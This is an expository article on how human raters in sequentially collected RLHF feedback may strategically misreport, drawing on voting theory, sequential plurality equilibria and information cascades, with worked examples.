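# Strategic behaviour by later raters when human feedback is collected in sequence

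## How feedback is collected in sequence, and what counts as strategic

Companies that build chatbots and other AI systems pay people, called raters, to judge what the systems produce, and then train the systems on those judgements. When several raters judge the same item one after another, a later rater may see or guess what the earlier ones said, and may gain by misreporting her own view. Economists and political scientists studied this incentive in elections and committees long before anyone trained a language model, but researchers on AI feedback have taken it up only in the last few years.

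Raters' judgements enter training mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls the dominant method of its kind. A language model first writes two or more outputs for the same prompt, the text a user types in. Raters compare the outputs or score each one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second program that assigns a score to any output, to match the raters' judgements as closely as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

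The fitting usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a rater prefers output $a$ to output $b$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}},$$

where $r$ is the reward. If $a$ leads by one point, raters should choose it about 73% of the time.

Several people's reports can be combined at two points in this chain. Sometimes the developer combines them before fitting a model. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people independently judge each of about 40,000 pairs on a six-step scale, then averaged the three judgements that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number. With four or five raters, such a rule tends to drop a lone extreme mark. In other projects, only one person judges each item, and fitting the reward model combines everyone's choices into a single scoring function. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024),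 in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, call this a "rather intransparent or flawed" way to aggregate.

The aggregation rule is the method for combining many reports into one result. It matters because raters often disagree. MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four judgements on each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that raters disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of these pairs, not counting pairs where they had only slight preferences.

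### Three things that "sequential" can mean

Collection is visible if later raters see earlier judgements of the same item, or a running total, and hidden if no rater sees another's judgement before reporting their own. *When Models Disagree* (2026) describes a small visible scheme in which one human annotator and four language models labelled public comments separately, then saw one another's labels and could revise their own. Most of the theory of sequential voting concerns visible collection.

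Feedback can also be collected over many rounds, with the system changing between them. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model a system that collects ratings every week or so, trains on them, and uses the newly trained model to write the next outputs. Once customers' experience shows which responses were better, the system they propose reduces the weight of raters whose reports were far off. A rater in this model need not see anyone else's report, but she has to consider her own future influence, because each report affects how much her later ones will count. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) suggests showing raters the current model's behaviour between rounds, and adds that this may also show them how their preferences influence the training. Honest raters could use that information, as could raters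 who want to steer the training.

The remaining arrangement is a two-stage procedure whose second stage depends on the first. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, started with three raters per response and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points on a five-point scale. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a longer procedure that starts with two annotators, adds two more if they disagree, and adds another two if no three of the four agree. Information can leak here even if no annotator sees another's label. A fifth annotator who knows the rule and her place in the sequence also knows that the vote so far is split. She is therefore more likely than usual to be pivotal, meaning that her report changes the result, given all the others.

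Two-stage collection can also tempt early raters to leave faults unreported. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), annotators marked 5,150 of 9,000 machine-written captions as faulty, and 4,174 of those went to a slower second round for detailed correction. If the same people work on both rounds of such a scheme, reporting faults in the first makes more work for them in the second.

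### What a truthful report is

A report is truthful if it matches the rater's own judgement, formed from what she knows. It is a strategic misreport if she departs from that judgement to get a better outcome, such as more pay or less work. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalises this distinction by giving each rater a reward function with parameter $\theta^*$. A truthful rater's choices are random draws from the Bradley-Terry model with $\theta^*$, while a strategic rater draws hers from the same model with some other $\tilde\theta$ that suits her better. An occasional slip doesn't count as a misreport, because truthful choices are also noisy under this model.

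What counts as a rater's "own judgement" depends on what the developer asked. Coyne separates three roles: a rater may extend the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, give evidence about some fact, or decide with authority as a representative of the public. The 3,603 annotators behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) were told to follow their individual opinion rather than an external rubric. Under a company rubric, the same people might truthfully mark down an answer they privately enjoyed. We therefore need to know what a rater was asked before we can treat a gap between her taste and her report as proof of strategy.

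### Five explanations of one mark

Suppose a rater thinks a chatbot's answer deserves a 3 on a scale from 0 to 10. She can see that two earlier raters each gave it a 6, and the system will average the three marks. A 3 from her would make the average 5, so she strategically gives a 0 to bring it down to 4, closer to her own view. Conitzer and colleagues use nearly the same example, except that their rater only suspects the two 6s. An observer who knows only that the rater entered something other than 3 would have to consider four explanations besides strategy.

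She may have learned from the others. Perhaps they checked a fact that she could not, and she sensibly raised her mark a little. If so, her new mark is truthful, because her judgement has changed. The annotator in *When Models Disagree* revised 52.5% of the labels after seeing those of the language models. Of the 21 revisions, 12 matched a framing that a model had already used and 9 matched none of them. In one note, the annotator credits a passage that a model had quoted, which "showed me that the previous label had been too constricted". Someone who was only conforming would be unlikely to invent new labels, so this looks like learning, though it is one person's account and the other labellers were machines.

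Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgments to move toward a number they have seen, even one that carries no information. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) traces the term to a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, and notes that later studies also found a weaker effect in experts. The interface in *PrivacyAlign* (2026) guards against anchoring only through the order of its steps. Annotators submit their labels, preference and reasons before they see an AI-written comparison of the two responses, so the comparison cannot anchor their first answer. They can then learn from the comparison and revise what they submitted.

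A rater who conforms still thinks the answer deserves a 3 but reports a score nearer 6 because she does not like to stand out. With low effort, she never formed a judgement, and the 3 is only what she would have thought had she read the answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models low effort with a single number $\eta$, the probability that an annotator treats an item carefully; otherwise the label is a coin flip. When earlier marks are visible, copying them takes no more effort than flipping a coin and makes the rater's work look much better.

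| Explanation | Her likely mark | What would bring it back to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, to move the average | 0 | Taking the median instead of the average |
| Learning from others | 4 or 5 | News that the earlier raters had clicked at random |
| Anchoring | 4 or 5 | Hiding the marks until she has answered; news that they were random may not be enough |
| Conformity | 5 or 6 | A promise that nobody will see her mark |
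| Low effort | 6, or any mark at all | Pay or checks that make reading worth her while |

An observer can therefore infer very little from a mark of 5. A regular movement away from the earlier marks is better evidence of strategy, since learning, anchoring and conformity all pull towards them. To tell the other explanations apart, researchers have to change the conditions and observe what raters do. Ordinary training data is not enough, because it usually does not record why a rater chose a response or what she had seen by then. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that such datasets typically hold the prompt, the candidate responses and a label for the preferred one, and that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around a fixed preference.

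### Three motives

The direction in which a strategic rater shifts a rating depends on what the rater wants. The motive theorists have studied most is the desire to influence the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of raters who systematically misreport so that a language model repeats narratives they favour. In the case above, a rater with this motive would give a 0.

Pay can lead a rater to give a score they don't believe. For the Polish language models in *PLLuM* (2025), annotators could start live work only if they agreed closely enough with expert labels. For HelpSteer2, the vendor removed annotations from people who consistently disagreed with the others. Such rules are meant to catch careless work, but they also make agreement the safe choice for a rater who can see the earlier marks. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*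 (Hao and Duan, 2026) lists both payment and influence as reasons to misreport. It cites workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who falsely claimed experience or devices to get better-paid jobs. Those workers lied about themselves, which is different from lying about the quality of an answer.

The third motive, saving work, overlaps with low effort. A tired rater who clicks without reading or calculation is not acting strategically. But if a rater copies because she has noticed that it earns the same fee in a fraction of the time, her 6 is a strategic misreport. *How Humans Help LLMs* allows for this behaviour, since annotators may choose their own $\eta$ in response to how the developer checks and pays them.

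### When a rule leaves room for misreporting

An aggregation rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975, covers deterministic rules, which turn every possible set of rankings into a single winner without any element of chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, such a rule is strategyproof only if it has a dictator, one fixed voter whose favourite always wins.

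Strategyproof rules exist when these conditions don't hold. With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, because a vote for the option one likes less can only help that option. Taking the median mark is strategyproof when raters' preferences are restricted, so that a rater whose ideal is 3 prefers a result of 4 to 5, and 5 to 6. If two 6s are already in, neither a 3 nor a 0 from her will change the median. Conitzer and colleagues add that her only goal must be to bring the median closer to her own mark. A rater whose pay depends on agreement has a different goal and still gives a 6.

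Raters can manipulate RLHF even though comparing two chatbot answers looks like a vote with two options, because the reward model also scores outputs that nobody compared. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for learning from several people's preferences are not strategyproof. For one of them, they construct a worst case in which a single rater ruins the result by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to no one. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) adds that the vulnerability comes from raters' ability to misstate how strongly they prefer a response, and that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if raters choose without noise, because they can then misstate only which response they favour.

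In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) consider strategyproofness a less pressing concern when there are very many possible outputs and the goal is to produce a scoring function rather than pick a winner. They cite work on simple classifiers in which about 10% of evaluators had to act together to change the model substantially. Such typical-case findings are compatible with worst-case results, but neither bears directly on a small group of raters who share one item and can see each other's marks.

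The theorem guarantees that a beneficial misreport exists somewhere, but not that the rater can find it. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters who lack full information about others' preferences may have less incentive to manipulate, though they compare relying on such ignorance to computer security through obscurity. A rater who can see the earlier marks can work out which misreport helps her. If our rater sees two 6s, her best mark under averaging is 0; if she sees two 0s, it is 9. If she sees nothing and thinks the two cases equally likely, she can expect to gain nothing by giving a mark other than 3.

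Earlier raters can anticipate how later raters will respond. Two raters who want the average to be 6, and who expect the third to give a 0, can each give a 9. Game theorists analyse such sequences using the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which every rater's choice is the best one from that point on, after every possible history of earlier reports. They find it by working backwards. They first determine what the last rater would do in each situation she might face, then what the rater before her would do knowing that, and so on back to the first rater.

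## Theory: voting in turn when everyone's preferences are known

The simplest case for this backward reasoning is an open plurality vote, in which the option with the most votes wins. A fixed group of voters chooses among a few options. They vote one at a time, in an order they all know, and each sees every earlier ballot. They also know exactly how the others rank the options, so they learn nothing from earlier ballots about which option is better. The model leaves out anchoring, conformity and carelessness, so a voter who chooses anything other than her favourite does so for strategic reasons.

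Xia and Conitzer (2010), in *Stackelberg Voting Games*, named this model after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first and its rivals react. The model fits a roll-call vote in a parliament fairly closely. It fits human feedback on AI less well, because raters rarely know one another's preferences so well, but it shows how visible ballots alone can change a group's choice.

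### Working back from the last voter

Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Paradoxes in Sequential Voting*, describe an example with two voters, which they credit to Xia and Conitzer. The first voter, here called Ines, ranks the options A, C, B, from best to worst. The second, Tom, ranks them B, A, C. If options tie, C beats B and B beats A.

To solve the game, we start with Tom and find his best reply to each thing Ines might do.

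| Ines votes for | Tom's best reply | Winner | Place in Ines's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B, on the tie-break | Last |
| B | B | B | Last |
| C | Nothing he does matters | C | Second |
| Nobody | B | B | Last |

Ines can work out this table before she votes. Her favourite cannot win, and only a vote for C stops B from winning. She therefore votes for C, and C wins even though both of them prefer A to C.

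If Tom votes first and chooses B, Ines replies with C, which wins on the tie-break. That is Tom's worst result, so he does better to vote for A, which then wins. If both voted for their favourites, B would win on the tie-break. The same two people can therefore end up with any of the three options, depending on who votes first and whether they vote truthfully.

The method is the same for larger groups, but the table grows quickly. With three options and the right to abstain, each voter has four possible ballots. The second voter may face any of 4 situations, the third any of 16, the fourth any of 64 and the fifth any of 256. A full solution for five voters therefore covers 341 decisions, including the first voter's.

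### Two options: the majority gets its way

These problems do not arise when there are only two options. Desmedt and Elkind (2018) proved this in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, first presented in 2010. Their proof assumes that voters may abstain, and that each voter prefers to abstain unless her ballot would improve the result for her, even slightly.

Each voter in their model can follow a simple rule. She adds the votes already cast for an option to the number of people still to come who prefer it. Suppose she prefers A, and write $p$ for past votes and $f$ for future supporters. She votes for A if

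$$p_A + f_A = p_B + f_B \quad\text{or}\quad p_A + f_A = p_B + f_B - 1,$$

and otherwise abstains. Her vote turns a forecast tie into a win, or a forecast defeat by one vote into a tie. The last voter has no future supporters to count, so the rule is plainly right for her. Desmedt and Elkind then show that if everyone after a given voter follows the rule, it is also best for that voter, and so on back to the first.

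It follows that the majority's preferred option always wins, whatever the voting order, and that nobody votes for the option she likes less. This goes a little beyond strategyproofness, which takes the others' ballots as fixed, whereas later voters in a visible vote can react to a changed ballot. The theorem implies that with two options, their reactions never make a vote for A hurt A.

The vote count is much less informative than the winner. Suppose three people prefer A and two prefer B. If A's supporters go first, they win 3–0, because all three votes are needed to keep B's supporters from forcing a tie. If B's supporters go first, they abstain because they cannot win. A's first two supporters also abstain, and the last one votes, so A wins 1–0. Desmedt and Elkind show that, in general, the winner can receive anything from one vote to one more than the number of people who prefer the loser.

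This distortion comes from abstention, which isn't possible for a rater who has to judge every item. If everyone must vote, choosing one's favourite still never makes the result worse. But once the result is certain, a voter who cares only about the result has no reason to prefer either vote. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants only the winner, but it could mislead one who treats a 3–0 vote as stronger evidence than 2–1.

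### Three options: votes that hurt the option they support

Once there are three options, an extra vote for an option can hurt it. In one of Desmedt and Elkind's examples, four people with rankings A-C-B, B-C-A, B-C-A and C-A-B vote in that order. In equilibrium, the first votes for A, the second abstains, the last two vote for C, and C wins. If the first voter had voted for C instead, C would only have tied with B.

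Her vote for A works as a threat. While A has a vote, the two people who prefer B know that if they vote for B, the last voter will vote for A, so they settle for C. If she votes for C at the start, they no longer have to worry about A. They both vote for B, and the last voter can only bring C level with B.

Desmedt and Elkind also show that rankings alone may not determine the result. Suppose three people vote in turn, their rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B respectively, and ties are broken at random. If each would rather gamble between her best and worst options than accept the middle one, they all vote truthfully and the options tie. If each would rather have the middle option for certain, the first voter votes for B, which wins. Had she voted for A, the other two would have voted for C, her worst option. In this second case, whoever votes first gets her middle option, so any of the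 three options can win if the voters rotate places.

The strangest ballots appear in an example with seven voters. Three people who rank the options A-C-B vote first, then two who rank them B-C-A, then two who rank them C-B-A. All seven would rather gamble between their best and worst options than get their middle one. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 4–3 and B by 5–2 in head-to-head votes. Yet C receives no votes, and A and B tie with three each.

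One supporter of A abstains and the other two vote for A. One supporter of B votes for B, but the other votes for A, the option he likes least. A now leads B 3–1. C's two supporters can no longer bring C level with A, so both vote for B to force a tie.

The odd vote for A leaves C no chance. If both of B's supporters had voted for B, A and B would have been tied 2–2, and C's supporters could have made it a three-way tie, which B's supporters like less than a tie between A and B. The abstention helps A for a similar reason. If all three of A's supporters had voted for A, B's two supporters would have voted for B and C's supporters would have had to join them, so B would have won outright.

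### A Condorcet winner loses to a false first vote

Babichenko and colleagues found a smaller example in which one early misreport determines the outcome. It has five voters, and ties are again broken at random.

| Voter | Ranking, best first | Vote in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, A, B | B |
| 2 | A, C, B | C |
| 3 | A, C, B | C |
| 4 | B, A, C | B |
| 5 | C, B, A | C |

A beats both B and C 3–2 head to head. But C, Voter 1's favourite, wins the election 3–2 because Voter 1 votes for the option she likes least.

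Voters 2 and 3 want A to win. If both vote for A, it leads B by 2–1. Voter 4 then votes for B, making it 2–2. C can no longer win, and Voter 5 prefers B to A, so she votes for B and it wins. That is the worst result for Voters 2 and 3. If only one of them votes for A, B and C tie, which is worse for both voters than a certain win for C. They therefore both vote for C, and Voter 5's vote gives it a majority.

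If Voter 1 had voted truthfully for C, B would have had no votes when Voters 2 and 3 voted, so they could have safely voted for A. Voter 4 would have seen that B could not win and cast a third vote for A, to stop Voter 5 from creating a tie between A and C. A would therefore have won. If all five had voted truthfully, A and C would have tied.

The Condorcet winner can also lose under truthful plurality voting, so its defeat is not peculiar to voting in turn. A harder test is whether a Condorcet loser, an option that loses every head-to-head vote, can win. Desmedt and Elkind left this question open for their model. Babichenko and colleagues, whose voters treat ties slightly differently, built an example with six voters in which C loses to both A and B by 4–2 and still wins. One early voter, who ranks the options A-C-B, votes for C because if she voted for A, the others would vote for B, her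 last choice. Another, who ranks them B-C-A, votes for C because a vote for B would lead to a win for A, his last choice.

Approval voting does not prevent these results. Under this rule a voter may support as many options as she likes, much as a rater might mark every acceptable answer. Babichenko and colleagues give examples with three options in which the Condorcet winner loses, and others in which the Condorcet loser wins. What happened to Ines and Tom cannot happen under approval voting, or under plurality with ties settled at random, because with three options neither rule lets an option win if everybody ranks it below some other option. With four options, such an option can win under either rule.

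### How bad the result can be, and how often

Xia and Conitzer prove that many voting rules besides plurality have the weakness shown in these examples. They use a measure called the domination index, which counts how many voters beyond half the electorate a group needs to force any result it likes, however everyone else votes. The index is 1 for plurality and for every other rule that elects an option whenever more than half the voters put it first, because a bare majority that votes together always wins under these rules.

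By the theorem, a rule with a low index can produce very bad outcomes. If every option can win under the rule and there are at least five voters, some set of preferences leads to a winner that almost every voter ranks last or second to last, and that loses all but one of its head-to-head votes. A low index usually means that a rule respects majorities. In a visible vote, it also means that any majority can carry out a threat, and earlier voters have to account for all those possible threats.

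However, the theorem guarantees only that such preferences exist. If more than half of the voters have the same favourite, they can make it win by all voting for it, whatever the others do. The disastrous outcomes can therefore occur only when no option is the favourite of a majority.

Simulations by Xia and Conitzer suggest that the paradoxes may also be rare, and so a poor guide to the typical visible vote. The simulations compared the backward-induction winner with the winner under truthful voting, for plurality and for veto, a rule under which each voter votes against one option. On average, more voters preferred the backward-induction winner. It is debatable whether this makes the strategic winner "better", according to slides for a course at Duke University, where both researchers then worked. A head count ignores how much people gain or lose.

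Hidden voting can also lead to bad outcomes. Desmedt and Elkind give an example with four voters who all rank A first. If two vote for B and two for C, no one can elect A by changing only her own ballot, so they are stuck in a bad equilibrium. In a visible vote, backward induction always leads such a group to elect A. But this is a weak argument for visible ballots, since four people who all liked A best would probably vote for it even if ballots were hidden.

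### Who gains from their place in the order

The last voter has the easiest decision, because she sees every other ballot and only has to compare the results she can still bring about. But she may have very little left to decide, so voting last doesn't necessarily give her the most power. Tom votes last and gets his worst result, as does the last person in the circular example when everyone prefers the middle option to a gamble.

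Early voters gain from being unable to take their ballots back. In the example with five voters, Voter 1 does not want B to win. Her vote for B influences Voters 2 and 3 only because they know she cannot switch to C later. If she could, they would have less reason to fear that B would win. Letting raters change their labels after seeing the others', as in the scheme for public comments described earlier, therefore weakens this kind of commitment.

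A voter can even make a commitment by abstaining. *Sequential Voting with Confirmation Network* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2018) studies committees that choose a chair from among their own members. Each member most wants to win, and otherwise wants a colleague he approves of to win. In an example with five members, Member 5 is the most popular and wins if Member 1 votes for him. If Member 1 abstains, Member 2 has to vote for Member 1, because otherwise Member 3, whom Member 2 does not approve of, would win. Member 1 then becomes chair with a single vote, on the tie-break.

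Neither voting first nor voting last is best in every case. Voting early helps if a vote that cannot be withdrawn changes the risks others are willing to take, while voting late helps if the earlier votes have not already decided the result. The late voter's advantage is easier to use because she has fewer votes to predict.

### When the voter cannot foresee later ballots

In many open votes, a voter can see the earlier ballots but does not know what the remaining voters want. *The Complexity of Online Manipulation of Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2013) studies a manipulator in this position. She may have allies among the people still to vote, but she knows nothing about the others' preferences. She looks for a ballot that guarantees a result she finds acceptable, even if every remaining voter who is not an ally does their best to prevent it.

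Under plurality, this calculation is easy. She and her allies should all vote for the acceptable option that is currently furthest ahead. She then assumes that every outsider will vote for the leading unacceptable option. If her option at least ties in that case, it will at least tie however the outsiders vote. A lone voter with three outsiders still to come can guarantee a tie only if her option already leads by two votes. If she votes last, her option can be one vote behind. Without knowing others' preferences, then, mostly late voters can be sure of influencing the result.

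For some other rules, the manipulator's problem is extremely hard. Hemaspaandra and colleagues designed a rule that makes the problem PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The rule is quite artificial, since it treats the ballots as true-or-false values and checks whether they satisfy a logical formula written into a candidate's name.

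More ordinary rules can also be hard to manipulate if some people's votes count for more than others'. For rules that award points according to rank, Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that the weighted problem is easy if every place below the top earns the same number of points, and NP-hard otherwise. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case of an NP-hard problem in a reasonable time. In principle, the result covers a system that combines rankings and gives more weight to raters with good records.

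Such results offer little protection to a small group. If four people still have to rank three outputs, there are only 6<sup>4</sup>, or 1,296, ways they can do so, and a computer can check them all immediately. Hardness also concerns the most difficult cases, which may be unusual, and the paper calls for studies of typical ones. Finally, these problems are about guaranteeing a result, but a rater who is satisfied with a good chance of success can guess what the others will do and vote accordingly. When votes have equal weight, the problem is easy to solve even for approval-style rules under which each voter supports a fixed number of options.

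### How much knowledge and foresight people need

The elaborate examples assume that voters play a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, object that this requires a voter to know exactly what all her peers prefer and to carry out several steps of backward induction, which they note people typically fail to do.

The objection is strongest against strategic votes by early voters. In the five-person example, Voter 1 votes for B in order to elect C. If the others vote for their favourites, A and B tie with two votes each and C loses. A truthful vote would have served her better, because A and C would have tied. If only Voter 5 is strategic, B wins, which is Voter 1's worst result. Her plan works if Voters 2 and 3 see the danger and expect her to know that they will. If she doubts their foresight, she should probably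 vote for C.

Ines has a much easier problem. Once she votes for C, it wins whatever Tom does, so his mistakes cannot hurt her. She only has to know that he would otherwise vote for B. The last voter in any group can see the tally and does not need to predict what anyone else will do.

The two assumptions therefore become easier to satisfy as the vote goes on. Babichenko and colleagues consider complete knowledge of preferences unrealistic for large electorates but more plausible for small committees. Three to five raters per item would make a small committee, but raters who work separately for a contractor may know nothing about one another. They are more likely to know one another's views if they belong to a small, stable team or if different groups are openly pushing for different results.

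Meir and colleagues also show that voters can be strategic with much less information. In their model, a voter has a rough idea of each option's score, perhaps from a poll, and considers the results that seem possible given those scores, without assigning probabilities to them. She switches to another ballot if it is at least as good as her present one in every case she considers and better in some. Suppose a poll gives A 45 votes, B 40 and C 15. A voter who prefers C, then B, then A can see that C cannot realistically win and switch to B. She does not need to know anyone's full ranking or to reason backwards.

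A running total in a visible collection gives raters the same sort of information. If Meir and colleagues are right, we should expect early raters to try elaborate schemes to manipulate later ones rarely, if at all, and late raters to abandon hopeless options quite often. In their simulations, this simpler kind of strategic voting generally produced a better winner than truthful voting did. The experiments discussed later address how people behave in such situations.

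### One comparison and several

The most useful result for AI feedback is the contrast between two options and three. Suppose raters compare two outputs, the majority's choice wins, and each rater cares only about which output wins. Then seeing earlier votes gives no rater a reason to misreport, even if the raters know one another's preferences perfectly. This assumes that each rater already knows which output she prefers and isn't trying to find out which answer is correct.

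Neither a choice among three outputs nor a ranking has this protection. Suppose a developer awards 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for last. Two raters have both ranked the outputs B-A-C, so B has 4 points and A has 2. A third rater's honest ranking is A-B-C, which would leave B ahead by 5–4. If she instead reports A-C-B, A and B tie at 4. She needs only the running total and simple arithmetic, so the objection that people are bad at backward induction does not apply to her.

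Raters may still have a reason to vote strategically if developers replace rankings with a series of comparisons. Take three raters with the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. They first compare A with B, and then compare the winner with C. If everyone is truthful, A beats B and then loses to C, which is the worst result for the rater who likes A best. She can do better by voting for B in the first comparison, because B would then beat C. Her first vote is formally between A and B, but it determines whether B or C wins overall.

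In *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, Xia, Conitzer and Lang study a model in which people vote on linked yes-or-no issues one after another, with everyone voting simultaneously on each issue. They find that the final outcome can be one that nearly everyone ranks near the bottom, even though each vote is between two options.

The on-screen format therefore isn't enough to show whether a comparison is safe from strategic rating. HelpSteer3-Preference averages its raters' marks, so in a version where raters saw earlier marks, a later rater could exaggerate the strength of her preference to shift the average. Even under a plain majority vote, only a rater who cares solely about the current pair has no reason to lie about it. Every comparison feeds the same reward model, so a rater who wants to influence the trained model is voting in a much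 longer series of linked votes.

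## Theory: voting in turn when each rater holds part of the evidence

With two options, a voter who already knows which she prefers has no reason to misreport after seeing earlier votes. But in many judgements of AI outputs, raters aren't sure which option is better. For example, two answers to a medical question may give different doses, only one of which is right, and all the raters want to pick the right one. Economists model this by giving each person a signal, a private piece of evidence that points to the better option more often than not. An earlier vote is useful to a later rater because it hints at the earlier rater's signal.

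### How a cascade starts

Suppose that answers A and B are equally likely to be the better one, and that each rater's signal is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The raters report in turn and see all earlier reports. The first rater has only her own signal, so she reports it. If she reports A and the second rater's signal is also A, he reports A. If his signal is B, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume he reports B. Two reports of A therefore mean that both raters' signals were A.

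The third rater's signal says B. A signal for A multiplies the odds on A by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and a signal for B divides them by 4. For her, the odds are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 4 \times 4 \times \frac{1}{4} = 4,$$

so she still puts 80% on A, and reports A. With a signal for A she would have put 98% on it and reported the same thing. The fourth rater knows this, so he learns nothing from her report. He is in exactly the position she was in, and so is everyone after him. This is an information cascade. Ali and Kartik (2011), in *Herding with Collective Preferences*, trace the idea to 1992 papers by Abhijit Banerjee and by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch. In the standard version, each person cares only about whether her own choice is right.

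The third rater truthfully reports which answer she believes is better, given everything she knows. But whoever counts the reports can't learn her own signal from hers. If eleven raters all report A, a developer who treats their reports as independent will put the odds on A at 4<sup>11</sup>, or more than four million to one. The correct odds are 16 to 1, because only the first two reports carry any information.

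A cascade can also settle on the worse answer. The first two signals are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. When they disagree, the next two raters are in the same position as the first two. With eleven raters, the majority is right about 94% of the time if raters see earlier votes and 99% if they don't, and adding more raters hardly improves accuracy when votes are visible. With only three raters, the majority is right 90% of the time either way, because two matching votes are already a majority. In a very small panel, showing earlier votes only makes the tally less informative, since a 3–0 vote may conceal signals that were split 2–1.

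In this example a cascade starts once one option leads by two votes, but Ali and Kartik show that the required lead can be quite different if signals are more reliable for one option than for the other. A herd can even begin on the option with fewer votes. Suppose raters check an answer for a well-hidden error. If there is an error, each has a 30% chance of finding it, and if there is none, each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking she has found one. A report of an error is therefore much stronger evidence than a report that the answer is fine. If two raters say the answer is fine and a third reports an error, a fourth who finds nothing wrong should still put about 71% on there being an error, so she votes with the third rater.

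### Why a rational voter may ignore the crowd

A rater may care about whether the group gets the right answer, rather than whether her own report is right. The third rater in the earlier example has seen two votes for A, but her own signal favours B. Two more people will vote after her, and the majority wins. If either of them votes for A, A wins regardless of her vote, so her vote matters only if both vote for B. If she expects them to report their own signals, two votes for B would mean that the other four signals are evenly split and her own breaks the tie. She should therefore vote for B, even though she thinks A is probably better.

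She estimates a 16% chance that both later raters will vote for B. If they do, B is 80% likely to be the better answer, so her vote helps. In the other 84% of cases, her vote does no harm.

A rater in a hidden vote reasons in the same way. She cannot see the other ballots, but she knows that hers matters only if the other four are split 2–2, so she too goes by her own signal. Dekel and Piccione (2000), in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*, prove a general version of this. If a hidden vote has an equilibrium in which everyone follows the same rule for turning a signal into a vote, and that rule depends on the signal, then following it is also an equilibrium when people vote in turn, in any order, or in groups. Later voters know more than earlier ones, but the extra knowledge does not help them, because each already votes as though she knew the others were evenly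 split, or one vote short of whatever threshold applies.

This complicates the notion of a strategic misreport. The third rater believes A is better but votes for B to improve the outcome, so she is misreporting by the definition used so far. Yet the developer learns what she found from her vote, which was not the case with the truthful vote in a cascade. If the developer had asked what her own check showed, B would have been the truthful report.

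### Where the argument stops working

The theorem requires that there be only two options. Dekel and Piccione point out that with three, a vote can be pivotal in more than one way, and voters will revise their view of which is likely as the votes come in. A rater who sees five votes split between A and B and none for C can be fairly sure that her vote will matter only between A and B, whereas in a hidden vote she would also have to allow for C.

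Voters must also be alike before they receive their signals, so that it makes no difference who cast which vote. Suppose the first of three raters is an expert who is right 95% of the time, and the other two are right 80% of the time. The expert votes for A and the second rater votes for B. The third rater, whose signal is B, can see that the expert voted for A. The expert's signal slightly outweighs the other two, so A is 54% likely to be right and the third rater votes for it. In a hidden vote, she would not have known which side the expert was on and would have voted for B.

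If the expert votes first, others can learn from her. Dekel and Piccione report that this order is best in some simple cases where everyone wants the right result, but that it is easy to construct others where it isn't. They also cite work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen in which people want to appear well informed, and it is best for the expert to vote last.

No such symmetry is needed if a proposal passes only with everyone's approval. A voter is then pivotal only if everybody else says yes, because a single no defeats the proposal. Dekel and Piccione show that essentially all the equilibria are therefore the same whatever the voting order. A developer who releases an answer only if every rater approves it would have less reason to worry about visible votes, at least if the raters care only about the decision.

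Under other rules, visible voting can occasionally do better than hidden voting, though in the best-known example the first voter has to vote the opposite of what she finds. Suppose an answer is acceptable only if all three raters find it sound, but the rule approves it with two yes votes. The first rater votes no if she finds it sound and yes if she finds a fault. If she votes yes, the other two vote no, and the answer fails. If she votes no, the other two report their own findings, and the answer passes only if both find it sound. The group always makes the right decision, and Dekel and Piccione show that no hidden vote could achieve this here. In practice, the raters would all need to know this code, and anyone who read the first vote literally would get her finding backwards.

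### The crowd can still win

The theorem shows that voting by one's own signal is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Ali and Kartik show that a cascade can also be an equilibrium, even among people who care only about the group's result. In this equilibrium, each person votes for whichever option looks better given the earlier votes and her own signal, just as she would if only her own choice mattered.

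The third rater's decision depends on how she expects later raters to vote. If they will report their own signals, she has a reason to vote for B. But if they will follow the first two votes whatever she does, A will win and she has no reason to vote for B. She then has a reason to vote for A if she cares even slightly about her own vote being right.

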